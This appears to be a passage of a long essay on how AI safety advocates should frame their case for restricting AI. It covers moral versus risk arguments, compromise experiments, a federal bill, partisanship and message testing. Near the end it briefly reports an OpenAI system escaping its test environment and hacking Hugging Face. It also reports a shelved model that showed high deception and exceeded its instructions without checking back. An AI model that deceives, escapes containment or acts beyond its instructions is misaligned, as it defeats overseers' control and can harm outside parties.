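In Friis and Riley's survey, a "better" AI does a job more competently and cheaply, which removes the main reason to keep it out of the job. But someone who supports a pause because of extinction risk may worry more about a more competent system, since catastrophic risk may grow with competence. The study therefore gives no reason to think that risk-based support for a pause would fade as AI improves. The complaint that AI isn't good enough does fade, but advocates of a pause have never relied on it.

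AI safety advocates should perhaps avoid arguing that chatbots are useless and error-prone. The argument may win some quick agreement, but each new model will weaken it, and people who joined the campaign because AI worked badly will have little reason to stay once it works well.

The finding that a single general attitude underlies people's views of different uses of AI could help or hurt a moral campaign. If disapproval spreads from one use to another, anger about AI companions might lead people to support restricting frontier AI. But approval might spread too. Someone who opposed superintelligence out of a general distaste for AI could drop that objection after a chatbot helped them through an illness, even though the help isn't evidence about whether anyone can control superintelligence. They would have less reason to drop a narrower objection about who has the right to risk everyone's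 lives.

Even if moral supporters are more loyal, a moral campaign might end up with fewer supporters than a risk-based one. Suppose (these figures are also invented) that a moral campaign persuades 30% of voters to support a pause, and four in five of them still do after several years of useful AI. That leaves 24%. If a risk-based campaign persuades 60% and loses half of them, it still has 30%. The moral campaign would come out ahead if it persuaded slightly more people at the start, or if the risk-based campaign lost more of its supporters. An advocate who chooses moral language because its support may last longer is therefore also assuming that it will attract enough people.

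## Effects of moral framing on compromise and political division

People who would oppose a technology regardless of its benefits may also reject any law that permits some of it. That would help a campaign for a total ban, but most laws depend on compromise. The most direct evidence on whether moral messages make people less willing to compromise comes from three experiments by Kodapanakkal and colleagues on Americans' views of surveillance technology and hiring algorithms.

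### Two kinds of message, equally persuasive

In the first two experiments, participants read a neutral description of a technology, said how much they supported it, and rated how closely their position was tied to their sense of right and wrong. A week later they read one randomly assigned message and answered again. The first experiment (2,151 people) was about crime surveillance and the second (1,590) was about hiring algorithms. The third (1,015) was also about hiring algorithms, but it took place in a single sitting and added tests of compromise.

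The control group read only the neutral description. Everyone else also read about the technology's disadvantages, with a factual example. The nonmoral message was that the technology was expensive and inefficient. The first experiment had two moral messages, one about harm and one about liberty, while the later experiments used a single one that combined harm with unfairness.

The table compares each group with the control group, in standard deviations.

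| Experiment | Message | Increase in opposition | Change in moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Surveillance | Moral (harm) | 0.44 | +0.24 |
| 1. Surveillance | Moral (liberty) | 0.42 | +0.16 |
| 1. Surveillance | Nonmoral | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| 2. Hiring | Moral | 0.44 | +0.22 |
| 2. Hiring | Nonmoral | 0.46 | −0.15 |
| 3. Hiring | Moral | 0.78 | +0.55 |
| 3. Hiring | Nonmoral | 0.67 | −0.20 |

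Moral and nonmoral messages turned people against the technology to a similar degree. But the moral messages strengthened moral conviction and the nonmoral ones weakened it, although the smallest drop, 0.10, was only marginally significant. With an effect of 0.55, a randomly chosen reader of the moral message would have stronger conviction than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 65% of the time. With an effect of 0.10, the figure is about 53%.

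In the third experiment, the nonmoral message lowered people's moral conviction but made their positions more certain and more extreme. A campaign that avoids moral language can therefore still win firm supporters.

### The compromise game

In the third experiment, participants also played a game for real money. Each was paired with someone who took the opposite side on hiring algorithms, and each picked one of six policies, ranging from full use of the algorithm to none. They reached a deal only if both picked the same policy. The researchers measured compromise by the share of the payoff that a participant's choice would give the other player. A participant who opposed the algorithm and picked a complete ban offered the other player nothing and would probably get no deal.

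People who read the moral message offered 0.16 standard deviations less than the control group. If you picked one person from each group at random, the reader of the moral message would offer less about 54 or 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the message had no effect. The nonmoral message had no detectable effect. But advocates usually choose between two messages rather than between a message and silence, and the gap between the moral and nonmoral groups was only about 0.10 standard deviations, too small for an experiment of this size to distinguish reliably from chance.

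The other tests of compromise gave mixed results. Participants rated two mayoral candidates who shared their position on the algorithm. One would vote against anything less than that position, and the other would make concessions in return for gains elsewhere. Participants also rated two managers who differed in the same way. Readers of the moral message viewed the uncompromising candidate more favorably than readers of the nonmoral message did (0.16) and were less willing to work with the flexible manager (0.25). The two groups did not differ reliably in their ratings of the flexible candidate or the uncompromising manager.

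These differences all point the same way, which is somewhat reassuring, but several of the statistically significant ones only just passed the threshold. The experiment supports, at most, the conclusion that one moral message makes people slightly more stubborn, at least for a few minutes. Repetition might strengthen the effect, as Kodapanakkal and colleagues suggest, and nobody knows whether it would be larger or smaller on an issue the parties already fight over. Length may matter too. Kodapanakkal and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with very brief moral messages that found no effect on moralization, so a placard slogan may have less effect than an article or a speech.

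A campaign also sometimes needs stubbornness. People who hold a moral conviction about an issue tend to be more politically active, and an advocate who is sure the restriction is right may want supporters who won't bargain it away.

### A warning of catastrophe may moralize too

The experiments don't support advising AI safety advocates who want compromise to talk about risk instead of right and wrong, because a warning of catastrophe is also a moral message by the experimenters' standard.

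The harm message in the first experiment raised moral conviction at least as much as the liberty message did, so talk of damage and misuse can apparently moralize an issue without any appeal to rights. The later experiments can't separate the effect of harm claims from that of moral language, because their moral message used both "immoral" and "harmful". To find out what a risk claim does, researchers would have to compare a sober estimate of the chance of catastrophe with the same estimate plus moral language.

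The participants' emotions hint at how that test might turn out. Only the moral messages made people angrier and more disgusted than the control message did. Disgust was associated with stronger moral conviction in both experiments that measured it, and anger was in one. Fear was unrelated to moral conviction. Perceived risk rose after both kinds of message, so it can't easily explain why only the moral ones strengthened moral conviction.

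A warning that frightens people without making them angry might therefore moralize the issue less. "Engineers don't yet know how to control these systems" doesn't blame anyone the way "companies are gambling with your life" does. This is a guess from exploratory correlations, but it would be easy to test. If it is right, advocates should pay as much attention to whom they blame as to whether they use words like "wrong".

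### Leicht's case against a mass movement

A movement repeats its message for years to people who then have to act together, so it might harden attitudes more than a single experiment does. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht argued that trying to build one would probably do more harm than good, largely because movements struggle to change their demands.

He thinks campaigners' demands on AI policy need to change as the technology changes. A movement founded to stop development at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would now be campaigning for something unworkable. But supporters judge a movement by whether it wins what it originally asked for, and often see a new demand as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. Leaders of an AI safety movement would struggle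 to show their followers that a change of plan was working, because no one can see whether the risk of extinction has fallen.

Leicht also expected the movement to lose control of its own agenda. Arguments about humans losing control of AI are complicated, so organizers would recruit people through worries about jobs, the environment or inequality, and those causes might then take over. Politicians would get laws that look like AI regulation but don't reduce the danger. Opponents could also dismiss real public concern as the work of paid organizers. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and Leicht credits this partly to their belief that the opposition to it was genuine.

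His last worry is guilt by association. Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates, but only if people can tell them apart, which is hard when both rely on the same funders. He would prefer a mix of narrow groups that each represent one constituency, such as artists or young people.

The point about changing demands applies most to technical rules, such as limits on the computing power used in training. It applies less to a ban on superintelligence, which would not go out of date whenever a company releases a new model, although lawmakers may need to revise its definition of superintelligence. A ban would give a movement the simple, lasting demand that Leicht says AI safety lacks. The movement's followers might then be reluctant to accept anything less, which would leave the groups lobbying for them less room to bargain.

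### The deal that safety groups refused

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered safety groups a bargain by releasing a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes them as saying that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

The draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks that covered the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. In exchange, the AI industry would get preemption, meaning federal law would override state laws. Roll Call reported that the draft would preempt laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but not laws about how people use them. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and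 Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

Prominent safety groups opposed the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, said the draft would turn the minimum standard set by the states into a maximum, and that states had protected families from technology companies while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

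The opposition went well beyond AI safety. MacKenzie reports in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI* that more than 200 state lawmakers from both parties signed a letter warning that companies would use the clause in court against laws it was never meant to cover. The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

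Most of these objections are about consequences. A person can reject a bargain because it gives up too much, without thinking that bargaining is wrong. At least one of the groups was open to a different federal law. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Marsha Blackburn lists the Alliance for Secure AI among the supporters of her bill for a single national standard.

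In *The Flood*, Leicht attributes the refusal to two tactical decisions. The groups expect a better deal later because public concern about AI is growing. They have also committed themselves to the broad alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium. Its members include unions, child safety campaigners and populists, most of whom would never give up state laws in return for narrow rules on frontier AI.

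He doesn't call either decision unreasonable, and he admits that the draft would probably have failed anyway. But he worries that another member of Congress who cares about AI safety, but disagrees with the coalition about copyright or privacy, may conclude that proposing a new compromise will bring a scolding and a hostile ad. He also complains that ARI said nothing about the draft's safety measures in its campaign, which included an ad that ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

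The next few months went somewhat better for the groups than he had feared. A revised version, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House on July 23. Americans for Responsible Innovation said that the sponsors had addressed some of its critical concerns, but it still objected to preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as sponsors the same six representatives, three from each party, who had released the draft. None of them had dropped out because of the ads, and no other representative had joined them. Stan reported that by September senators were negotiating over a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, a considerably bigger concession to safety than the frameworks in the House draft.

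A better offer is useful only if it becomes law in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first bill has a 20% chance of passing if advocates accept it, and that refusing it leads to a bill next year that is twice as protective and has a 15% chance of passing. Refusing offers more expected protection if the delay is ignored. But an advocate who expects dangerous systems within two or three years should give a year's delay a lot of weight, and few safety groups think they have plenty of time.

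We can learn little about moral framing from this episode, because the groups' leaders had tactical reasons for their position and chose it before the emotional ads ran. Any effect like the one in the compromise game would show up among Massachusetts voters, who may now be less willing to let Trahan accept a better version of the same trade.

### Why climate change became partisan

Some advocates hope to avoid a partisan fight by appealing to values that everyone shares, such as not wanting their children to die. In an online debate, one writer replied that climate activists had tried this by appealing to concern for future generations and polar bears, but climate change still became one of the most partisan issues in the United States.

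The writer gave two main reasons why climate change became a partisan issue. Carbon taxes and limits on drilling threatened particular industries, which spent decades and a lot of money presenting climate change as a left-wing cause. The proposed solutions, such as regulation and international agreements, also resembled policies the left already wanted. Activists then added to the division by taking positions on many unrelated subjects, so a sceptical Republican could reasonably suspect that climate policy was part of a wider political agenda.

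AI safety has similar weaknesses. A pause would threaten some of the richest companies in the world, and it would require regulation and a treaty. The writer advised advocates to engage in whatever politics the goal requires and to stay quiet about unrelated issues, such as zoning reform.

Another participant thought this discipline would make little difference, because the American political system makes any sufficiently prominent issue partisan, whatever its advocates do. They expected that AI would probably become partisan by 2028, and favored keeping it out of the headlines for as long as possible and passing useful bills while few people are watching. This advice conflicts with almost everything that campaigners for a pause are doing, because Congress is very unlikely to pass a ban on superintelligence without attracting attention.

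Campaigners presented protecting the ozone layer as a clear moral duty as well as a technical problem, and the issue received plenty of attention, yet it never divided the parties as climate change did. The evidence of damage was clear, and industry cooperated in finding a solution. Moral appeals therefore do not inevitably divide people, although they did not prevent division over climate policy. The two cases suggest that the behavior of the affected industry matters a great deal, but they are too few to establish much.

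Gun control in the United States is closer to what critics of moral framing fear. Americans mostly treated it as crime prevention until 1977, when activists took over the National Rifle Association's convention and turned the organization toward defending the right to bear arms. The debate then became much more about identity and principle. But the same event gave one side a powerful organization, so the change in framing does not fully explain the division that followed.

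### How divided are American voters?

American voters are so far less divided over AI than over climate change. Pew Research Center reported in November 2025 that Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI in daily life, although their views on regulation differed. In several polls from March to August 2026, opposition to data centers was about 10 to 20 percentage points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, depending on the question. This gap may partly reflect the older dispute about the environment, because data centers raise similar arguments about energy and water.

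A December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States, found no link between left–right ideology and support for regulating AI (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*). People who thought AI was risky were more likely to say it needed regulation, and support was especially high in the US. But the ideology result combines all seven countries, so there could still be a left–right gap in the US. If the gap were 0.7 points on the seven-point scale in the US and zero elsewhere, the combined gap would be only about 0.1.

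In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 poll, 69% of respondents favored a ban on superintelligence and 9% opposed it. If Republicans made up 45% of the sample, at most a fifth of them opposed the ban, even if every opponent was a Republican. Support could still have differed widely by party. If all non-Republicans backed the ban, only 31% of Republicans did, and about half were undecided.

Undecided voters are the most likely to follow their party, and the parties have begun to send signals about AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* comes from Bernie Sanders and a Democratic congressman. Steve Bannon also supports a ban, but he has much less influence over Republicans in Congress than Sanders has among Democrats. In October 2026, a Democratic group that supports AI regulation spent $2.5 million on ads against two Republican senators (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC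 spends against Senate Republicans*). A Republican who first hears about AI safety from an attack on their own senator may well decide that it is a Democratic cause.

Others are trying to prevent this. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, announced a $15 million project in July to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Leicht wants many more such groups, each able to make the case in its own party's terms, because a bill will probably need 60 votes in the Senate. He points to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where one group spent heavily to elect the safety advocate Alex Bores, another spent heavily to stop him, and the candidate favored from the start won. Leicht says contests like that have led congressional leaders to advise members not to take any position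 on AI.

These findings don't show that moral framing divides Republicans and Democrats. Kodapanakkal and colleagues cite research in which people with moral convictions were more intolerant of those who disagreed with them, but their own experiments measured willingness to compromise, not the distance between the parties. A moral message could narrow that distance if it persuaded both parties equally. In real campaigns, strong moral language also tends to come with publicity, money and endorsements from politicians, any of which could cause the division on its own.

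An experiment could separate the effect of moral framing from the effect of party sponsorship. Researchers would show voters the same proposal with either a moral or a risk-based argument, and randomly attribute it to Democrats, Republicans or both. If the moral argument widened the gap between the parties regardless of the sponsor, the framing would be responsible. If it widened the gap only when one party was the sponsor, advocates should worry more about who speaks for them than about the words they use.

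### Moral conviction and violence

The most serious worry about moral language is that it might lead someone to violence. The best-known evidence comes from Mooijman and colleagues (2018), in *Moralization in social networks and the emergence of violence during protests*. They studied tweets about the 2015 Baltimore protests, which followed a man's death from injuries he suffered in police custody. More moral language in one hour predicted more arrests later. In separate experiments, people who saw an issue as moral were more willing to endorse violence at a protest about it, especially if they believed others shared their view.

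Arrests are an imperfect measure of violence because they also depend on what the police do, and saying in a study that violence is acceptable is very different from committing it. The protests were also not about AI. Still, the finding about shared views should concern anyone building a movement, because much of a movement's work is convincing supporters that many others agree with them. The danger is probably greatest when the moral language is aimed at named people, because calling a particular researcher evil gives supporters a person to attack rather than a law to vote against.

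Switching to risk claims would not remove the danger of violence. Someone who believes that a company has a 10% chance of killing everyone can talk themselves into violence just by calculating the expected deaths, even if they don't think AI is immoral. The defense against that reasoning is itself a moral boundary, a rule against violence that people keep even when convinced that breaking it would save lives. Scott Alexander defends such a rule in the case of assassination.

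## Effects of each framing on persuasion and credibility

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, describes a British experiment from March 2026 in which human extinction did less than any other AI harm tested to make people willing to act. Yet the essay also reports that ControlAI had used the extinction warning to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians, from several parties, to back AI safety measures. Voters, policymakers and AI researchers trust advocates for different reasons, so a message that wins over one audience can lose another.

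### Which messages move the public?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to take action, such as signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score.

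Forcing people to choose between messages stops them from calling everything important, but it produces only a ranking. Even if all 18 messages made people keener to act, one would still come last. The test didn't ask anyone to sign anything. A single message could also lower the result for its whole theme. One about an AI therapist that left its user doubting what was real accounted for most of the poor result for mental health. The paper's abstract overstates the result by placing existential risk last in every demographic group, since it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

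In the British experiment, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on its index, job losses 58 and extinction 14. These scores are relative, not percentages of readers moved. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

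Messages about job losses did much better in the American test than in the British one. The countries and methods differ, but Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups suggest another reason. Participants cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely connected this to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. A message about job losses can therefore describe what worries people most without giving them anything to demand.

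Convincing more voters that AI is likely to cause human extinction may not lead more of them to treat AI as a top issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters presented in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

### Fear, hope and belief

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna varied the tone of a warning about AI while keeping its subject the same. She divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful one covered only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

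The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. But readers also found this article less credible, which limited its effect.

The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and readers who felt hopeful were less likely to support the pause. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the US regulates drugs. The hopeful article increased it slightly more than the others, apparently because readers found it more credible and came away thinking that regulation would work. The differences between the three articles were too small to distinguish from chance.

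Johanna urges caution because she tested many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so something else in the writing could explain the results. Still, her explanation for the hopeful article's results fits *UK Compass*, a British study in which participants rated the persuasiveness of policy messages moment by moment. The most persuasive messages named someone responsible, a tangible consequence and a remedy. Hopeful messages without a named actor or a concrete plan did well at first but very poorly once people had thought about them.

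Campaigners for a pause have the most reason to frighten people, but they may also lose the most credibility by doing so. A believable plan might restore some of that credibility, but if it makes readers hopeful, they may see less need for a pause.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares a moral boundary with a risk claim. Trippenbach and colleagues and Social Change Lab varied the harm, and Johanna varied the tone. Kodapanakkal and colleagues found moral and nonmoral messages equally persuasive, but their nonmoral message was about cost and inefficiency.

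An experiment that made the comparison would describe the same proposed ban on superintelligence to everyone and randomly vary the argument:

- Risk claim: experts think there is a serious chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, and no benefit justifies taking that chance now.
- Moral boundary: no company has the right to build a machine that could replace humanity, even if it proved safe.
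- Both arguments together.
- No argument, only the description.

A study comparing moral and risk arguments for a ban would need messages with the same length, speaker and emotional intensity. Participants would say whether they supported the ban and trusted the speaker, and could then sign a petition or donate part of their payment. Testing separate samples of legislative staff and machine learning researchers would show whether an argument that persuades voters alienates experts.

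The experiment would have to be large. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by one to four percentage points, and none increased donations. If support for a ban differs by three points between people shown moral arguments and people shown risk-based ones, researchers would need about 4,400 people per message for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming support is near 50%. With 300 people per message, as in Johanna's study, they could reliably detect only a gap of about 11 points or more.

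The best-known message tests of 2026 don't compare moral boundaries with risk claims. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, was for a comparison of harms such as job losses, warfare and surveillance. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compared policies in a survey of 1,007 likely US voters. Its results suggest that the alternative to a policy may matter more than the wording of the argument for it. Respondents preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe, to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the same ban by 66% to 21%. Advocates of a ban therefore have to go beyond "it's dangerous" or "it's wrong" and explain why standards would not be enough.

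### Blunt warnings to policymakers

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that advocates in politics lose credibility by saying too little. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner at which he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest guest suggested that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that a much bigger worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

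Soares also describes a disagreement over SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. He had advised its drafters to be far more explicit about extinction. One drafter concluded from the veto that this advice was wrong, since a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares pointed to Republicans such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who treated AI regulation as a matter of competition with China or of protecting established companies. He inferred that they had never heard the real argument. He writes that a bill seems "fishy" when it asks for annual reports from companies that might kill everyone, and that people notice. He accepts that the episode fits both views.

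His better evidence comes from seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is impressive for a book with such a blunt title, but most elected officials declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised it privately would do so publicly. Blunt warnings can evidently convince some powerful people who still won't agree in public.

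Even publicly agreeing with a risk claim may not commit a politician to restrictions. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* describes a European politician who repeated the AI companies' own extinction warning and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules they had accepted in the United States. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. ControlAI demands more by asking parliamentarians to back safety measures publicly, which gives campaigners a commitment to hold them to.

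Nearly everything Soares's essay wants people to say is a risk claim, and the essay doesn't support moral condemnation. Soares uses "courage" to mean the content of what people say, not an aggressive tone, and he acknowledges that arrogance can cause a backlash. One reader agreed that advocates shouldn't sound ashamed, but thought it was usually a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when it isn't obvious to the listener.

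### Moral criticism and AI researchers

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, made the best-known case against moralized advocacy during a 2023 debate about pausing AI. He imagined two futures for the AI safety community. In one, the most talented young researchers go there to discuss the latest models, so when the public demands regulation, plenty of competent people are available to design it. In the other, the community resembles the environmental movement, with a broader reach but fewer of the experts it needs.

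Ngo had seen signs of the second future. Someone had called a friend of his, a machine learning researcher, "worse than Hitler." Other people hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because it felt like contributing to the problem. He compared environmentalists who block nuclear power with safety advocates who oppose useful research because it might help AI companies. His example was a critic of interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, who feared it would mainly help companies look safe.

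Ngo admitted that he had exaggerated both futures, and he supported public advocacy for strong regulation. One reader argued that the opposite outcomes were possible. Researchers could make fascinating progress too slowly to matter while drawing more talent into building AI, and a movement like environmentalism could win legislation, treaties and hundreds of billions of dollars for clean technology. Ngo replied that he cared about how people think as well as what they achieve, since a movement that understands the problem clearly has a better chance of solving it.

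Other critics think the comfortable culture that Ngo wanted to protect was already distorting people's judgment. Researchers who want to keep their friends and contacts at AI companies have a reason to keep quiet about those companies, which is part of Elmore's complaint about people who stay friendly with lab employees. Ngo promptly made his employer more prominent in his post after a reader asked him to. The reader recalled becoming much more positive about advertising after joining Google and more cynical again after leaving.

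An advocate can criticize an AI company without assuming that everyone who works there is wicked. In an online exchange, an Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable saw about a 25% chance that this work was a horrible mistake. The employee thought it fair to condemn specific acts, such as breaking a commitment or hiding one's views to win favor, but said that calling lab staff evil would sound disingenuous to anyone who had met them. An opponent answered that tobacco workers could say the same, and that AI workers have less excuse because their chief executives have acknowledged the danger.

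The employee had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the point about credibility is sound. Researchers know the people the advocate is describing. They can check whether a company broke a promise, and the advocate gains credibility if the accusation is true. But if the advocate accuses colleagues they know to be conscientious, they may start to doubt the advocate's technical claims too.

No one has measured how many researchers moral criticism drives away. The 1,224 frontier-company employees who signed the July 2026 letter were evidently still willing to speak up after years of such criticism, though others may have stopped listening.

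Experiments on 10,800 Americans and Britons give little support to some researchers' complaint that risk claims about extinction distract people from bias and other present harms. According to the University of Zurich, texts about existential threats made readers more afraid of those threats, but the readers remained much more concerned about present problems.

### When warnings don't come true

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines that decade killed far fewer. In 1980 he accepted a bet with the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years as resources ran short. All five became cheaper after adjustment for inflation, and in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07. Opponents of environmental regulation have used his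 predictions ever since as a reason to ignore other warnings. But many scientists continued to respect him, and he won a MacArthur fellowship and the Crafoord Prize the same year he lost the bet. His failed forecast damaged his credibility much more with the people he most needed to persuade than with those who already took him seriously.

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, advocates lose more credibility the more certain they were. Suppose a listener equally trusts a sceptic, who puts the chance of an AI disaster by a certain year at 5%, and an advocate, who puts it higher, and the year passes without a disaster. If the advocate had said 20%, the listener should now favor the sceptic only slightly, by 54% to 46%. If the advocate had said 90%, the listener should favor the sceptic by about ten to one. Real listeners may be harsher, since they often remember the date and forget the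 probability.

Giving a date may not make a warning about AI much more persuasive. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a study in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at dates from 2026 to 2060. Shorter timelines made people slightly more worried about their jobs but didn't significantly change their views on government safety nets. A forecast about extinction might have a larger effect, but an advocate who says "this could happen within a few years, and we won't know in time" loses little by leaving out the year.

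Overstating expert agreement is risky for the same reason. In the online discussion of his essay on courage, Soares was quoted as saying that hardly anyone who had studied the issues thought the danger was really small. Readers objected that some informed critics put it at about 1%. One reader sympathetic to his argument suggested deleting the sentence because he didn't need it.

Smaller incidents can make a warning of extinction more believable, even though the warning can never be proved right in time to help the person who gave it. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious asked liberals and conservatives to turn a dial as they listened to arguments about AI. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, were fairly convincing to liberals but not to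 conservatives. For the second round, the firm replaced these warnings with the story of OpenAI's system escaping its test environment and hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Participants who might have dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering now found them plausible, and many were horrified.

The firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the story may not account for all of the improvement. But the story has an advantage over a forecast because it will still be true in five years.

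### Is it honest to use a moral argument because it works?

An advocate who worries only about risk might find that "no one has the right to build this" persuades more people. Whether to say it is partly a question of honesty. The AI safety community argued bitterly over a similar question in 2023.

The AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy and his co-author Gabe accused many of their colleagues of lying. They had met people who privately thought that progress toward artificial general intelligence should stop but publicly promoted responsible scaling policies, under which companies continue to build larger models as long as certain safety conditions are met. These people said they never stated anything false. Leahy and Gabe replied that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention. They argued that it was also bad strategy, because people had often told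 them that they were in the minority and that most of the AI safety community didn't want a halt.

Many readers thought this stretched the word "lying." One pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and is dishonest only if they deny wanting $20. Another worried that advocates would start treating real disagreement as dishonesty, since some of the accused might not want a halt.

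Leahy and Gabe had singled out the safety researcher Paul Christiano for his silence. Christiano happened to publish his view the same day. He thought a well-enforced global pause would significantly reduce the risk if the world were united behind it, but a pause in the West alone would have more ambiguous effects. He also thought governments should already be adopting rules that would often lead to temporary pauses. His position was more complicated than simply stopping or continuing development, and publishing it let others challenge it.

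The minimum wage example applies to asking for less than one wants, but not to giving a reason one doesn't believe. If an advocate says that building superintelligence would be wrong even if it were safe, listeners will expect that advocate to oppose a safe version. An advocate who would welcome a safe version has misled them about something that matters to their decision. Someone who thinks it is wrong to gamble with other people's lives can still say so honestly, because the risk is what makes it wrong. Advocates can test their argument by considering whether they would be comfortable if a listener asked, "Would you still object if it were safe?"

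The same check applies to messages about jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public pressure over everyday harms will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. This strategy is honest if the campaigners care about those harms and support rules that address them, but less honest if they count a parent who signed a petition about chatbots for teenagers as a supporter of a pause.

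Opponents have noticed that advocates test their messages. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, writes that he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, although he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organizations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. Companies test their messages too, and finding out which true statement people understand best is not propaganda. But an advocate who switches from warning about extinction to warning about water use because of a poll makes Ng's accusation easy to believe.

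Advocates may not be able to recruit people through other concerns and persuade them about extinction risk later. One campaigner who spent about a year at PauseAI's global organization originally expected this to work. But when the organizers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody responded, and campaigns about copyright got little attention. The campaigner now wants PauseAI to emphasize extinction risk in everything it does, including a protest against Google DeepMind for breaking safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul. The broken promise gave the protesters a moral complaint that anyone could check, and their signs and speeches explained that they cared about it because of the risk of extinction.

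## How each kind of restriction responds when risk estimates change

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the model had been expected to be a major improvement on the one OpenAI launched earlier that month, especially at working without human help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that it had also become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against its unauthorized behavior.

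A persistent model is useful because it keeps looking for ways around obstacles. But people put some of those obstacles there on purpose, so persistence can also make the model more dangerous.

### Better is not the same as safer

As AI becomes more capable, the case for a restriction changes in three ways. The objection that AI works badly no longer applies, which is why Friis and Riley's participants accepted more automation when they imagined a better machine. A catastrophe may become more likely. Society also gives up more benefits by keeping the restriction.

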